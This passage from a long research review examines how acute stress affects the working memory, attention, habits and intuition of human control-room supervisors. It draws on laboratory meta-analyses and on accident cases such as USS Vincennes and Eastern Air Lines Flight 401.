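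The improvement in stopping an action was less robust in Shields and Yonelinas's reanalysis. When they excluded the Stroop experiments, only four studies remained, and the improvement fell from 0.296 to 0.193 and was no longer statistically significant. When they instead excluded one large experiment whose stressor Roos and colleagues had questioned, it fell to 0.198 but remained significant. Shields and Yonelinas also acknowledged that two experiments with the same stop-signal test had found opposite effects of stress, and that their meta-analysis could not explain why.

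Dang (2017), in a commentary on *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, also disputed how Shields and colleagues sorted the tests. They had counted repeating a sequence back in order as a test of inhibition, but Dang considered it a test of working memory. Shields (2017), in *Response*, answered that the sorting followed earlier research. If Dang is right, part of the apparent difficulty in ignoring distractions is a loss of working memory. The distinction would matter little to a supervisor, who needs both abilities.

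A recent trial casts doubt on the improvement in stopping, because it found that stress made people worse at stopping an action. *Testing three models of cognitive stress effects* (2026) reports 606 test sessions in which researchers stressed some participants with ice water and mental arithmetic, and used drugs to raise stress hormones. The trial compared three theories of how stress affects thinking, and its results did not clearly favour any of them.

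Later experiments on flexibility conflict too. *Acute Stress Attenuates Cognitive Flexibility in Males Only* found that stress reduced flexibility in men but not in women, whereas *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching that is not modulated* found that people switched between tasks more easily for a short time after stress. Supervisors have to abandon a wrong explanation without any cue, which is different from switching between two tasks on cue, and there is little laboratory evidence on that ability.

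The working memory loss under high load is therefore the best supported of these results. It is evidence that stress impairs analysis, but not that stress impairs practised responses less. None of these tests compares a well-drilled action with reasoning about an unfamiliar problem, and the evidence that stress leaves quick control of action intact, or improves it, is weak.

### Why cortisol alone does not reproduce the losses

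By giving people cortisol, researchers can raise its level without causing stress. Shields and colleagues compared their results with an earlier meta-analysis of such experiments. A 10-milligram dose, which is small for this research, raises cortisol four to five times as much as a stressful task does, and 100 milligrams raises it about 50 times as much. If cortisol caused the losses, these doses should easily produce them.

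The effects of cortisol mostly do not account for the effects of acute stress. A dose of cortisol had almost no effect on flexibility (−0.010) or on ignoring distractions (+0.047). It impaired working memory at first, but people tested slightly more than an hour after the dose did better than people given none. After stress, by contrast, the impairment in working memory grew by about 0.18 for every half-hour between the start of the stressor and the test. It was also no larger in experiments where cortisol rose more.

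Something in the stress response besides cortisol must contribute. Noradrenaline is one candidate, for the reasons Arnsten gives. Shields and colleagues also suggest inflammatory proteins in the blood, which impair working memory and could explain why the loss grows, because they peak later than cortisol. People may also brood on how badly the interview went and have less attention left for the test. Cortisol may still contribute in combination with these, but a cortisol reading would be a poor guide to which supervisors can still think clearly.

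### Newer reviews of working memory

*Isolating Working Memory Gating Processes Under Stress* (Calderan, Gambarota and colleagues, 2025) pooled 42 studies of working memory with 2,008 participants and sorted the tests by what people had to do with the information. Stress reduced accuracy only when people had to hold some information and also keep updating it, not when they just had to hold it. Stress did not affect speed.

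To remember a set point for half a minute, a supervisor only has to hold a number in mind, but diagnosing a developing fault requires keeping some readings in mind while replacing others as they change.

Calderan and colleagues also ran their own experiment and fitted a model that separates how fast people take in evidence from how much evidence they want before answering. Stressed people took in evidence more slowly but were no less cautious, so their mistakes did not come from rushing. Telling them to take more care might not have helped much.

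Other results are less consistent. In *I'm going to fail! Acute cognitive performance anxiety increases threat-interference*, 45 stressed people responded more slowly than 41 controls in a letter-matching test (an average of 880 milliseconds, compared with 740) but were just as accurate. *The Effects of Psychosocial Stress on Memory and Cognitive Ability* (2020), a preprint that reviewed 51 studies of social stress and memory, found no overall effect on working memory. A meta-analysis that mixes easy and demanding tests could miss an impairment that occurs only in the demanding ones.

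Timing might account for some of the disagreement. *Time-dependent effects of acute stress on working memory performance* (2023) describes a wide range of results from standard laboratory procedures, including no effect, and proposes that the effect depends on when the test takes place. Geissler, Frings and Domes (2025), in *The effects of stress on working-memory-related prefrontal processing*, state that working memory is impaired mainly in the first 10 minutes after acute stress and again after more than 25 minutes. The Toledo operators' 54-minute search for the open valve would have covered both periods. But the laboratory stressors ended within 15 minutes, and no one has established that the same timing applies to stress that lasts an hour.

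### Packing a knapsack under stress

Diagnosing a fault uses several of these abilities at once. Doroc, Yadav and Murawski (2025), in *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity*, tested them together with a problem that has a definite right answer. In the knapsack task, people see a set of items, each with a weight and a value. They have to decide whether any selection of items reaches a target value without exceeding a weight limit. Suppose that the limit is 10 kg and the items are these:

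| Item | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 kg | $9 |
| B | 5 kg | $7 |
| C | 4 kg | $5 |
| D | 3 kg | $3 |

If the target is $13, the answer is yes, because A and C weigh exactly 10 kg and are worth $14. If the target is $15, the answer is no. A and B are worth $16 but weigh 11 kg, and no selection that fits is worth more than $14. A person can answer yes as soon as they find one selection that works, but can be sure of a no only after ruling out every selection.

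The researchers measured how hard each problem was by how close the target came to the best value that anyone could achieve:

hardness measure = |target − best achievable value| ÷ total value of all the items

The four items above are worth $24 in total. A target of $13 gives 1 ÷ 24, or about 0.04, and a target of $9 gives 5 ÷ 24, or about 0.21. A lower number means a harder problem, because near misses are difficult to tell from solutions. The experiment used eight items, which allow 256 selections. In Doroc and colleagues' example screen, the limit is 80 kg and the target is $158. The best selection that fits is worth $165 and all the items together are worth $224, so the measure is 7 ÷ 224, or 0.031. This is one of the hard problems, which ranged from about 0.027 to 0.032, while the easy ones were around 0.10.

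The 42 participants were mostly university students, with an average age of 21.5. Each came to the laboratory twice, usually a few days apart. One session began with the Trier test and the other with its easy version, and half the group had the stressful session first. In each session, they then solved 72 knapsack problems over about an hour. They had up to 40 seconds to think about each problem and 3 seconds to answer, and earned 70 Australian cents for every correct answer.

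The main analysis covered the 27 people whose cortisol clearly rose in the stressful session. They correctly answered 90 per cent of the easy problems and 69 per cent of the hard ones, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The table shows the change associated with each additional standard deviation of cortisol.

| Outcome | Change, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all problems | −1.7 | −3.1 to −0.3 |
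| Accuracy when the 40 seconds ran out | −4.5 | −6.9 to −2.0 |
| Accuracy when the person finished in time | −0.7 | −2.0 to +0.7 |
| Chance that the 40 seconds ran out | +1.7 | +0.2 to +3.3 |

The overall loss of 1.7 points is small. The participants got about 20 per cent of the problems wrong, so it amounts to roughly one extra mistake for every twelve they would have made anyway. Most of the loss came from the one-third of problems on which they ran out of time. When they finished in time, higher cortisol was not associated with a significant loss of accuracy or with slower decisions.

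On those problems, people with higher cortisol answered "no" more often. That is a natural answer for someone who has run out of time without finding a solution, but it is wrong whenever a solution exists. When time ran out in the stressful session and the right answer was yes, accuracy was only 57 per cent. A supervisor who runs out of time before finding the cause of an alarm could similarly conclude, wrongly, that there is no cause.

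The link with the time limit is only suggestive. Doroc and colleagues analysed it only after noticing it in the data, and they had not registered any of their analyses in advance. Every problem had the same 40-second limit, so time ran out mainly when a person was already struggling. To learn whether a deadline makes stress more harmful, researchers would have to assign different deadlines at random.

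Among the 27 people, stress impaired performance about equally on easy and hard problems, although Doroc and colleagues had predicted a greater loss on hard ones. That difference appeared only in the full sample, and only with one of three measures of stress. Stress may affect something that every problem requires, such as control of attention, or 27 people may have been too few to detect a difference.

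Even the easy problems took participants 30 seconds on average, so all the problems required analysis. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether stress affects analysis more than recognition.

The results also do not contradict the finding that cortisol alone causes few losses. Doroc and colleagues measured people's cortisol, rather than giving them any, to gauge how strongly they had responded to the judges. That response also includes noradrenaline and the other changes that stress causes. Most of their results were similar when they simply compared the stressful session with the calm one.

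### When people decide better after stress

Shields and Yonelinas also worked on an experiment in which stressed people scored better on a questionnaire about everyday decision-making. In *Exposure to acute stress enhances decision-making competence*, Shields, Lam and colleagues (2016) put 61 students through a group version of the Trier test while 58 others read quietly and did sums. All of them completed the questionnaire about 15 minutes after the stressor ended. It checks, for example, whether people answer consistently when a question highlights the benefits of an option and then its drawbacks, and whether they know the limits of their own knowledge.

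The researchers scaled the scores so that the unstressed group averaged 100. The stressed group averaged about 106, a moderate effect size of 0.41, although the data are compatible with effects from 0.03 to 0.79. Scores also varied more in the stressed group, so some people probably benefited far more than others, and a few may have done worse. People whose levels of DHEA, another adrenal hormone, rose more tended to score higher, but this is only a correlation.

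Shields, Lam and colleagues had reasoned beforehand that a bad mood can make people think more analytically. That might help more with a questionnaire, where the main risk is a careless or inconsistent answer, than with a knapsack problem, where a person may search carefully and still run out of time. By this reasoning, a stressed supervisor with half an hour to decide whether to shut down a unit might judge the risks quite well, yet struggle to trace a fault in two minutes. But no experiment has compared the two kinds of decision in the same people, and the improvement needs replication because its interval comes so close to zero.

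### From students to trained supervisors

The average age was between 18 and 29 in all but three of the 51 experiments that Shields and colleagues pooled. Doroc and colleagues excluded anyone who was over 35, took medication or worked night shifts. Many people who work in control rooms would not have qualified for these experiments.

The effects of acute stress may depend on age. Mikneviciute, Ballhausen and colleagues (2022), in *Does older adults' cognition particularly suffer from stress?*, reviewed experiments on people with an average age of 60 or more. They estimated the effect of stress on working memory at +0.16 (interval −0.01 to 0.33) and on other executive functions at +0.07, with a much wider interval. They call the first effect an enhancement, but the interval includes zero, and only 12 studies provided figures for all the abilities they pooled. Older people may have fewer or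 less sensitive cortisol receptors in the brain, or may handle their emotions better. Most working supervisors fall between the two age groups, where there is the least evidence.

Experience does not stop people from having a stress response. In *Effect of acute stress on working memory in pilots* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2024), 21 pilots who took the Trier test had higher anxiety, heart rate and cortisol than 21 pilots who did an easy version. As in other people, the pilots' accuracy fell and their responses slowed as the memory load increased. But experience can reduce the load on working memory, because an operator who has seen a pattern before can treat five readings as one familiar situation. This helps supervisors deal with faults they know, but much less with unfamiliar ones that need analysis.

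Experience may also affect whether people see a demand as a challenge or a threat. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on emergency medical services, draws on earlier research to argue that clinicians' attention and movement can improve in a challenge state, whereas their working memory, recall and overall task organisation tend to suffer in a threat state. Practised supervisors should feel challenged more often than threatened, though an alarm pattern that nobody can explain could still threaten them. Hase and colleagues found only a weak link between these states and performance.

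To see whether harsher stressors do more harm, Shields and colleagues rated each one from 0, for something like a stressful video, to 4, for ordeals such as an hour as a mock prisoner of war. The Trier test scored 3. The working memory loss grew by about 0.13 with each point, so an explosion that might kill colleagues could plausibly impair working memory more than an interview. But this compares different experiments, and some of the harshest involved other strains. One chilled its participants for 90 minutes, and cold alone could impair thinking.

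Studies of real danger do not always find that it impairs thinking. *Assessment of Changes in Executive Functions and Attention of Cadets* tested military cadets before and after parachute jumps and found that some scores improved. Relief and practice at the tests could both have raised the later scores. The tests measured fairly basic skills, such as following a sequence and searching for items. The cadets also took the later tests once they were safely on the ground, whereas a supervisor has to do difficult thinking before the danger has passed.

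Another difference is that the stress in most of these experiments comes from something unrelated to the task, such as judges or ice water, whereas in a control room it comes from the problem the supervisor has to solve. The results could therefore overstate or understate the harm stress does in an emergency. If stress directs thinking towards its cause, as several theories hold, it might help a supervisor concentrate on the fault. But it might also draw attention to the most alarming part of the fault, which may not be the part that explains it. At Toledo, the high level in the drum was the obvious threat, but the explanation was a valve on another unit.

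Supervisors also have to do several things at once. Shields and colleagues left out tests of two simultaneous tasks because these mix working memory with flexibility. Control room work constantly combines these demands, so the effects measured separately may understate how much stress impairs supervisors. Stress will probably make most supervisors somewhat worse at keeping a changing picture in mind during an unfamiliar fault. The laboratory figures can't be used to predict how much worse, and some experienced supervisors may not get worse at all.

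## Narrowed attention

A supervisor can compare only the information they have noticed. People who have been through an emergency often describe tunnel vision, and since the 1950s psychologists have studied whether stress makes people take in less of what is in front of them. Staal concluded that most researchers in the field had come to believe it does. They usually call this attentional narrowing, which means using fewer sources of information, typically the ones that seem most important.

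### Easterbrook's hypothesis

The idea of narrowed attention comes mainly from Easterbrook's (1959) review of earlier experiments on animals and people, *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior*. A cue is any piece of information that could guide an action. Easterbrook proposed that arousal reduces the range of cues a person uses, and that people stop using peripheral cues before central ones. Performance improves if the lost cues were irrelevant, because there is less to distract the person, but gets worse if the task needed those cues.

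Suppose a supervisor has six indications on a console and becomes steadily more aroused. Assume for now that the supervisor always stops attending to the irrelevant ones first.

| Indications still in use | A fault with two relevant indications | A fault with four relevant indications |
|---|---|---|
| Six | Uses both, with four distractions | Uses all four, with two distractions |
| Four | Uses both, with two distractions | Uses all four, with no distractions |
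| Two | Uses both, with no distractions | Misses two that are needed |

Arousal that narrows an operator's attention to two indications is ideal for the simpler fault but harmful for the more complicated one. This is a reason to expect stress to impair analysis more than recognition, which often needs only one or two signs.

During an unfamiliar fault, though, supervisors do not yet know which indications are relevant. They keep paying attention to the ones that look important and may start ignoring a relevant one early on, as may have happened with the flow alarm at Toledo.

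Before an experiment, researchers also need to decide which cues are central. Otherwise, they can label as "central" whichever cues people kept using, and count any result as support for the idea that stress narrows attention.

### How an experiment on mice became a law of stress

Easterbrook's hypothesis could explain an older and more famous idea, that people perform best under moderate stress. On a graph, performance rises with stress and then falls, forming an upside-down U. Textbooks usually credit this curve to *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation* (Yerkes and Dodson, 1908), a study of how quickly mice learn.

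Yerkes and Dodson gave 40 mice a choice between a white box and a black one, and gave a mouse an electric shock if it started into the black one. Each mouse had ten trials every morning until it had made no mistakes for three days running. Yerkes and Dodson counted the trials each mouse needed before its mistakes stopped. They varied the strength of the shock and the difference in brightness between the boxes.

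| Difference in brightness | Shocks tested (in the experimenters' units) | Mice per shock strength | Shock that gave the fastest learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, so the choice was easy | Five, from 135 to 420 | 4 | 420, the strongest |
| Medium | Three, of about 125, 300 and 500 | 4 | About 300 |
| Slight, so the choice was hard | Four, from 135 to 420 | 2 | 195 |

A moderate shock worked best in the medium and hard versions. In the easy version, learning generally got faster up to the strongest shock, where Yerkes and Dodson stopped to avoid injuring the animals. *Cognitive, Endocrine and Mechanistic Perspectives on Non-Linear Relationships* (2005) points out that they did no statistical analysis and had as few as two mice in a group. They also never measured how aroused or stressed the mice were.

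Psychologists mostly ignored the curve for about half a century. According to Staal, it became a "law" after Broadhurst (1957) found that rats held under water swam faster the longer they had been submerged, up to a point, and then slower. Around the same time, other researchers suggested that a moderate level of activation is best for performance in general. Textbooks then printed the curve with arousal, motivation, stress or anxiety on the horizontal axis, as though these were the same thing. Hancock and Ganey (2003), in *From the Inverted-U to the Extended-U*, call the original paper "more cited than read" and want psychologists to abandon the law.

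The law's main weakness is that it can explain almost any result after the fact. Nobody can measure arousal directly, so researchers infer it from signs such as heart rate, or from the stressor they used. If stressed people do better, researchers can say they were below the peak of the curve. If they do worse, they must have passed it, and if nothing changes, the two groups must lie on either side. The curve fits both the cadets whose scores improved after parachute jumps and the students who packed knapsacks less accurately under stress, but it would also have fit the opposite results. Testing the law requires at least three levels of arousal and a prediction of where the peak will be, but most stress experiments compare only two levels.

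There is also evidence against a single scale of arousal. Staal describes work by the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who compared several stressors on the same task. Sleep loss slowed people without making them less accurate, mainly towards the end of the task. Noise reduced their accuracy but not their speed, also towards the end. Heat reduced accuracy near the beginning. If all three affected performance only by changing a single level of arousal, their effects should have been more alike.

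*Dissociating and linking divergent effects of emotion on cognition* still describes a looser version of the idea, in which some stress is helpful and a lot of it is harmful. That may well be true, but a control room manager can't use it to judge how much stress is too much.

### Experiments on narrowing

Weltman, Smith and Egstrom (1971) tested narrowing more directly. They sat people in a sealed pressure chamber and falsely led them to believe that the pressure was rising as it would in a dive to 60 feet. The participants did a visual task in the centre of their view while watching for a light at the edge. They were more anxious than a comparison group outside the chamber, and their hearts beat faster. They did about as well as the comparison group on the central task but missed more of the lights.

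Several older experiments that Staal reviews fit this result. People who expected an electric shock remembered the main features of a story but fewer of its details. In another experiment, people who had to keep a pointer on a moving target under threat of shock noticed less of what was happening around it. They did not clearly get better at following the target, so stress may reduce awareness of the periphery without improving performance on the main task. The psychologist Alan Baddeley found that attention also narrowed in divers working in open water, though less in experienced divers, probably because they were less anxious.

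Other researchers have tested the helpful side of Easterbrook's prediction with the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word. The word's meaning is irrelevant to the task, so it should interfere less when attention has narrowed. According to a rival theory, ignoring a distraction takes effort that stressed people cannot spare, so the word should interfere more. Chajut and Algom (2003), in *Selective Attention Improves Under Stress*, tested both predictions in a series of experiments, using threats to self-esteem, time pressure, difficult tasks and noise as stressors. Stressed people were better at attending only to what the task required.

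Booth (2018), in *Reduced Stroop Interference Under Stress*, investigated why stress can reduce Stroop interference, the delay in naming a colour when it clashes with the word shown in it. Fifty-nine students in Istanbul pressed a key to show the colour of each item. Half the items were clashing colour words and half were rows of symbols. One group expected very loud beeps at unpredictable moments and the other expected quiet ones, although everyone heard only three beeps, each a second long. The clashing words slowed the loud-beep group less than the quiet-beep group, and the two groups were equally fast with the symbols.

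Stress might have produced this result by strengthening control over distractions. In that case, people would have suppressed each word more strongly and responded more slowly when the colour it named was the right answer on the next trial. The loud-beep group showed no extra slowing, so Booth favoured Easterbrook's explanation. This evidence is weak, since the data were only about 2.8 times as likely if stress had no effect on suppression as if it had one. The main result looks sturdier, because Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *EEG Evidence of Acute Stress Enhancing Inhibition Control by Increasing Attention*, also found less interference from the words in 32 men who had held a hand in ice water.

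These results are hard to reconcile with the pooled experiments in which stress made people slightly worse at ignoring distractions, and with a recent study of firefighters. In *Acute stress is associated with increased auditory distraction*, Marsh, Robinson and colleagues (2026) tested 36 trainees who had just finished a realistic firefighting exercise and 30 university staff and students who had not. Participants sorted arrows on a screen while a sound played before each one. Occasionally, a burst of noise or a spoken word replaced the usual sound. These unexpected sounds slowed both groups, but they slowed the trainees more, especially at the start. Marsh and colleagues could not assign people to the groups at random, and the exercise was physically demanding as well as stressful, so the difference may not be due to stress alone.

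These results may differ because a Stroop word is always there and never signals danger, whereas an unexpected noise might. Stress could make people ignore steady background information but still turn towards anything sudden. A stressed supervisor would then look up at each new alarm and lose track of a slow trend, which would be a problem during a flood of alarms. None of these experiments tested this explanation.

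### Edges, priorities and explanations

Participants in the pressure chamber may have missed the lights because they saw less at the edge of their vision, or because they gave the lights less attention when the central task seemed more important. In 1970, Robert Hockey, another British psychologist, used loud noise to distinguish between these explanations. Noise made people concentrate on the centre when signals were more likely there, but not when signals were equally likely everywhere. It seems to have narrowed attention to what people thought mattered, wherever it was. Fear may not have the same effect, but if it does, a supervisor could miss a reading in the middle of the screen because it belonged to a task that seemed unimportant.

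A person can also have all the information and still keep believing the wrong explanation of it. The aviation paper *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management* (Wickens, 2005) uses the term "attentional tunnelling" for staying too long with one display, task or explanation, given what the person could miss. Someone fixed on an explanation may see a reading that contradicts it and assume the instrument is faulty.

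Most of the laboratory evidence is about whether stress makes people miss signals, such as a light. It is therefore much less certain that stress also makes them hold on to a wrong diagnosis.

### Tunnelling without stress

Wickens lists four causes of tunnelling in the cockpit, and fear is not among them. They are the position of a head-up display (which projects flight data onto the pilot's view through the windscreen), compelling three-dimensional displays, dealing with a fault, and complacency about automation. Hooey, Wickens and colleagues pooled studies of how well pilots notice unexpected events, such as another aircraft on the runway. Pilots noticed fewer of these events when they had advanced displays, including head-up displays and "highway in the sky" displays, which draw the planned route as a path to fly along. Hooey and colleagues attribute this to tunnelling and complacency.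 A pilot following a clear picture of the route has little reason to look beyond it, and may be relaxed.

Hard mental work can also narrow attention. Staal cites two studies of drivers in which it did, although an experiment that used sums of varying difficulty had mixed results.

Disagreements with automation seem especially absorbing. *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, by Dehais, Causse and Tremblay, describes flight simulator experiments in which operators' understanding of a situation conflicted with what the automated system was doing. Operators put almost all their attention into resolving the conflict and neglected critical information, including visual and auditory alarms. This is a problem for designers who use alarms to break an operator's concentration, since the operator may not notice them. These conflicts may be stressful, but they are also problems to solve, and people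 can become absorbed in a problem without feeling threatened.

The crash of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 in December 1972 is a well-known example of narrowed attention. The crew were circling near Miami on autopilot while they tried to find out why a landing-gear light had not come on. Its bulb had burned out. Somebody probably nudged the controls and released the setting that held the aircraft's altitude. A chime sounded as the aircraft began to descend, but nobody reacted, and it crashed in the Everglades, killing about 100 people. The crew did not know they were in danger until the last few seconds.

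Narrowed attention during an accident is poor evidence that the people involved were stressed. Fear could explain why the co-pilots of Air France 447 never mentioned the stall warning, but so could their effort to make sense of the missing airspeed readings.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and recorded the data, so investigators could compare its measurements with what the crew had said.

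The ship was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. US intelligence had reported that Iran was keeping F-14 fighters there. The airliner was on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and its route passed close to the ship. It did not answer the ship's radio warnings. The captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

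| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing steadily, past 12,000 feet | Descending towards the ship |
| Speed | About 380 knots | Accelerating, to about 450 knots |
| Identification signal | A civilian code | Also a military code linked with Iranian F-14s |

The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked properly. It concluded that an operator had probably left the identification equipment set to the distance of Bandar Abbas and picked up the military code from another aircraft on the ground there. Once the crew believed that an F-14 was coming, at least one of them unconsciously distorted later data to match. The inquiry called this "scenario fulfillment" and said that stress and fixation on the task might have played a major part. This was fixation on an explanation, since the correct height was available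 on the crew's consoles.

Critics have challenged this account. Commander David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, had judged that the aircraft was not a threat, and later blamed the Vincennes's aggressive handling. In 1992, *Newsweek* reported that the ship had been inside Iranian waters in pursuit of the gunboats, which the Navy's public account had left out. If these critics are right, much of the responsibility lies with decisions Rogers made before anyone misread a display.

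Other critics blame the equipment. Aegis showed an aircraft's height as a number on a small screen but not whether the aircraft was rising or falling, so operators had to remember earlier readings and compare them. During the incident, the system also changed the airliner's track number and gave the old one to a distant US military aircraft that was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would have correctly read a falling height, but for the wrong aircraft, so the error could have occurred without anyone distorting the data.

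Nobody measured the crew's stress. The inquiry inferred it from the circumstances and from interviews, and Yates and colleagues call the suggestion that it impaired the crew a conjecture by Wickens. That inference is reasonable, because the crew were in combat and believed that an aircraft was about to attack them. But they also had a heavy workload, very little time and a strong reason to expect an F-14, which could also explain their mistakes. The comparison with the Sides cannot separate these causes, because Carlson's crew were not fighting gunboats and so had both less to fear and less to do.

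The case fits the wider argument about automation in one respect. Aegis tracked the aircraft, but the crew had to identify it by comparing contradictory evidence in under four minutes. Even a calm crew might have misidentified it with those displays.

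## Habit, intuition and practised skill under stress

The argument about supervisors also depends on stress harming practised responses less than it harms analysis. A common claim is that stress switches people from thinking to habit, which would leave whatever they have practised intact. Arnsten's mechanism fits this claim, because the chemicals that weaken the prefrontal cortex also strengthen a region that supports habits. But a habit is not the same as a practised skill, and people also confuse habit with intuition and expert recognition.

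| Term | Meaning | An example in a control room |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | A situation triggers an action, whether or not the person still wants its result | A supervisor restarts a tripped pump as usual, although the pipe beyond it has burst |
| Intuition | An answer that comes to mind quickly, without deliberate reasoning | "It's probably the sensor again" |
| Expert recognition | Intuition that draws on long experience of similar situations | Pressure and flow fall together, and the supervisor at once suspects a leak |

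### Testing for habit with chocolate milk

To test whether an action is a habit, researchers train people to do it, make its reward worthless and see whether they carry on. Someone pursuing a goal should stop, but someone acting from habit should continue because the situation triggers the action regardless of its outcome.

In *Stress Prompts Habit Behavior in Humans*, Schwabe and Wolf (2009) used this test after stress. Some participants took the filmed version of the cold-water test, and others took its warm-water version. About 20 minutes later, everyone began choosing between paired symbols on a screen. In one pair, one symbol delivered a sip of chocolate milk half the time and the other never did. A second pair worked the same way with orange juice. After half an hour, the participants ate either chocolate pudding or oranges until they wanted no more, then chose between the symbols again.

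This time participants received no chocolate milk or orange juice, so they couldn't discover by tasting a drink that they no longer wanted it. They had to rely on their memory of which symbol produced which drink. The stressed participants kept choosing the symbol for the drink that matched the food they had eaten their fill of. But they also remembered these pairings less well, so stress may simply have made them learn less.

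In *Socially evaluated cold pressor stress after instrumental learning favors habits*, Schwabe and Wolf (2010) dealt with this problem by moving the ice water to after the learning and the meal. They analysed 51 people. The warm-water group stopped favouring the symbol for the unwanted drink, while the stressed group chose it as often as before. Both groups remembered the symbols equally well. People whose cortisol rose more chose the unwanted drink's symbol more often. The groups differed mainly in the first 15 choices for each drink, and after that both chose more or less at random.

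### Failures to reproduce the result

Smeets, Ashton and colleagues (2023), in *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?*, repeated both experiments as closely as they could, with Schwabe's help and larger groups of 80 and 95 people. They registered their methods and predictions in advance. Stressed and unstressed people behaved alike in both experiments. However, the unstressed people did not turn away from the unwanted drink either, so there was no goal-directed behaviour for stress to disrupt. This may be because the meal did not make the matching drink less appealing. In the first experiment, people afterwards liked it about as much as the other drink. The replications therefore show that the procedure is unreliable, but they can't show whether stress promotes habit.

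In *The Role of Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes in Food Consumption Under Stress*, Buabang, Boddez and colleagues (2023) made the drink taste bad by adding a colourless, odourless substance. Stressed and unstressed people both then avoided it. They suggest that the stressed participants in the original experiment may not have been acting from habit, since someone who has just had a hand in ice water might want something sweet for comfort, even on a full stomach. Their own result has a weakness too, because they analysed only 68 of the 158 people who finished. They excluded anyone who did not like both drinks well enough or had not learned to choose the right symbols.

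A study without a stressor supports their suspicion about the meal. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, used money instead of food and made one reward worthless by turning it into a loss. About two-thirds of the 107 participants clearly changed their behaviour. Those who changed least tended to still find the supposedly worthless reward attractive. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed two earlier experiments that had used food. Some of what researchers had counted as habit was probably people pursuing a reward they still wanted.

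Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem with a different test in *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*. In two experiments, 129 people first learned a rule. For pictures of natural things, such as a cow, the left key turned the screen blue and the right key turned it orange. For man-made things, such as scissors, the colours were reversed. About half the participants then went through the Trier test or a combination of ice water and mental arithmetic. Next, everyone practised pressing one key for each of eight pictures, 98 times per picture, to win money or avoid losing it. Finally, the money stopped and the colour rule returned, so the practised key was sometimes wrong.

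People made more mistakes and responded more slowly when the rule conflicted with the practised key, so the training had created some kind of habit. Stress did not make this worse. The data were about five times as likely if stress had no effect on habit strength as if it had one. The result was the same when Zwosta and colleagues compared only the stressed people whose cortisol had clearly risen with the unstressed people whose cortisol had not.

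### Where a shift towards habit may still occur

Stress may still promote habit in some people. Zwosta and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which stress was associated with less goal-directed behaviour only among participants with low working memory capacity. They did not measure working memory themselves, so their experiments can't rule out such an effect. If the finding is right, stress may leave these people too little capacity to work out the consequences of an action, so they repeat what they did last time. This explanation would not require a separate switch to habit.

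Some evidence also comes from brain activity. *Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning* reports that stress changed the balance between processing an action's outcome and linking a situation directly to a response, and that the change depended on how far training had progressed. According to the paper, however, the training may have been too short to produce the kind of habit that comes from thousands of repetitions.

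One difficulty for this whole line of research is that a laboratory habit is usually less than an hour old, while a supervisor may have acknowledged the same alarm for ten years. The experiments also differ from many emergencies in their timing. Participants in the 2010 experiment took the critical test 25 minutes after the stressor, and those in the experiment by Zwosta and colleagues took it at least half an hour after. The results therefore provide little evidence about the first few minutes, when noradrenaline is high.

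Habits may depend more on time pressure than on fear. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe an experiment in which people practised a set of responses and then had to change some of them. Long practice led to more habitual mistakes only when people had very little time to prepare a response. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, gave 60 people 600 milliseconds for each key press in a sequence that they had repeated over two days. Participants still partly suppressed the habitual press when another key offered a better chance of a reward.

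### Intuition and the bat-and-ball problem

People can give a quick, wrong answer to a problem they have never practised. The Cognitive Reflection Test, which the decision researcher Shane Frederick published in 2005, measures how often people accept such answers. In its best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to find the price of the ball.

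Most people first think of 10 cents. But the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs *x*, the equation is:

*x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10, so *x* = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents. The arithmetic is easy, and the difficulty lies in doubting an answer that seems obviously right.

Margittai and colleagues (2016), in *Exogenous cortisol causes a shift from deliberative to intuitive thinking*, gave volunteers either cortisol or a placebo before this test. Those who took cortisol gave more of the tempting wrong answers and fewer correct ones. This is evidence that a stress hormone can make people less likely to check their first answer, and supervisors need to make the same kind of check. When the level reading at Toledo fell to zero, the obvious conclusion was that the drum was empty. To reject it, someone would have had to ask whether the reading made sense while naphtha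 was still flowing in.

The evidence is limited, though. The test has only a few items. Cortisol alone does not reproduce most of the effects of stress, and it rises too slowly to explain a snap judgement in the first minutes of an emergency. Stressed people also scored better on the decision-making questionnaire that Shields, Lam and colleagues used, which is hard to reconcile with a general shift towards careless intuition.

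### How experts recognise a situation

Intuition can also be very good. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1986) studied how fire commanders choose between options when they have almost no time. They interviewed 26 commanders, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about 156 decisions made during 32 difficult incidents. In more than 80 per cent of the decisions, the commander recognised a familiar type of situation and knew what to do. Commanders compared two or more options side by side in fewer than 12 per cent.

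In Klein's model of recognition-primed decision-making, a fire commander notices a pattern, which brings to mind what matters, what to expect next and an action that usually works. The commander then imagines carrying out that action in this particular building and gives the order if it seems likely to work. If the commander foresees a problem, they adjust the plan, and they consider another only if they can't make the first one work.

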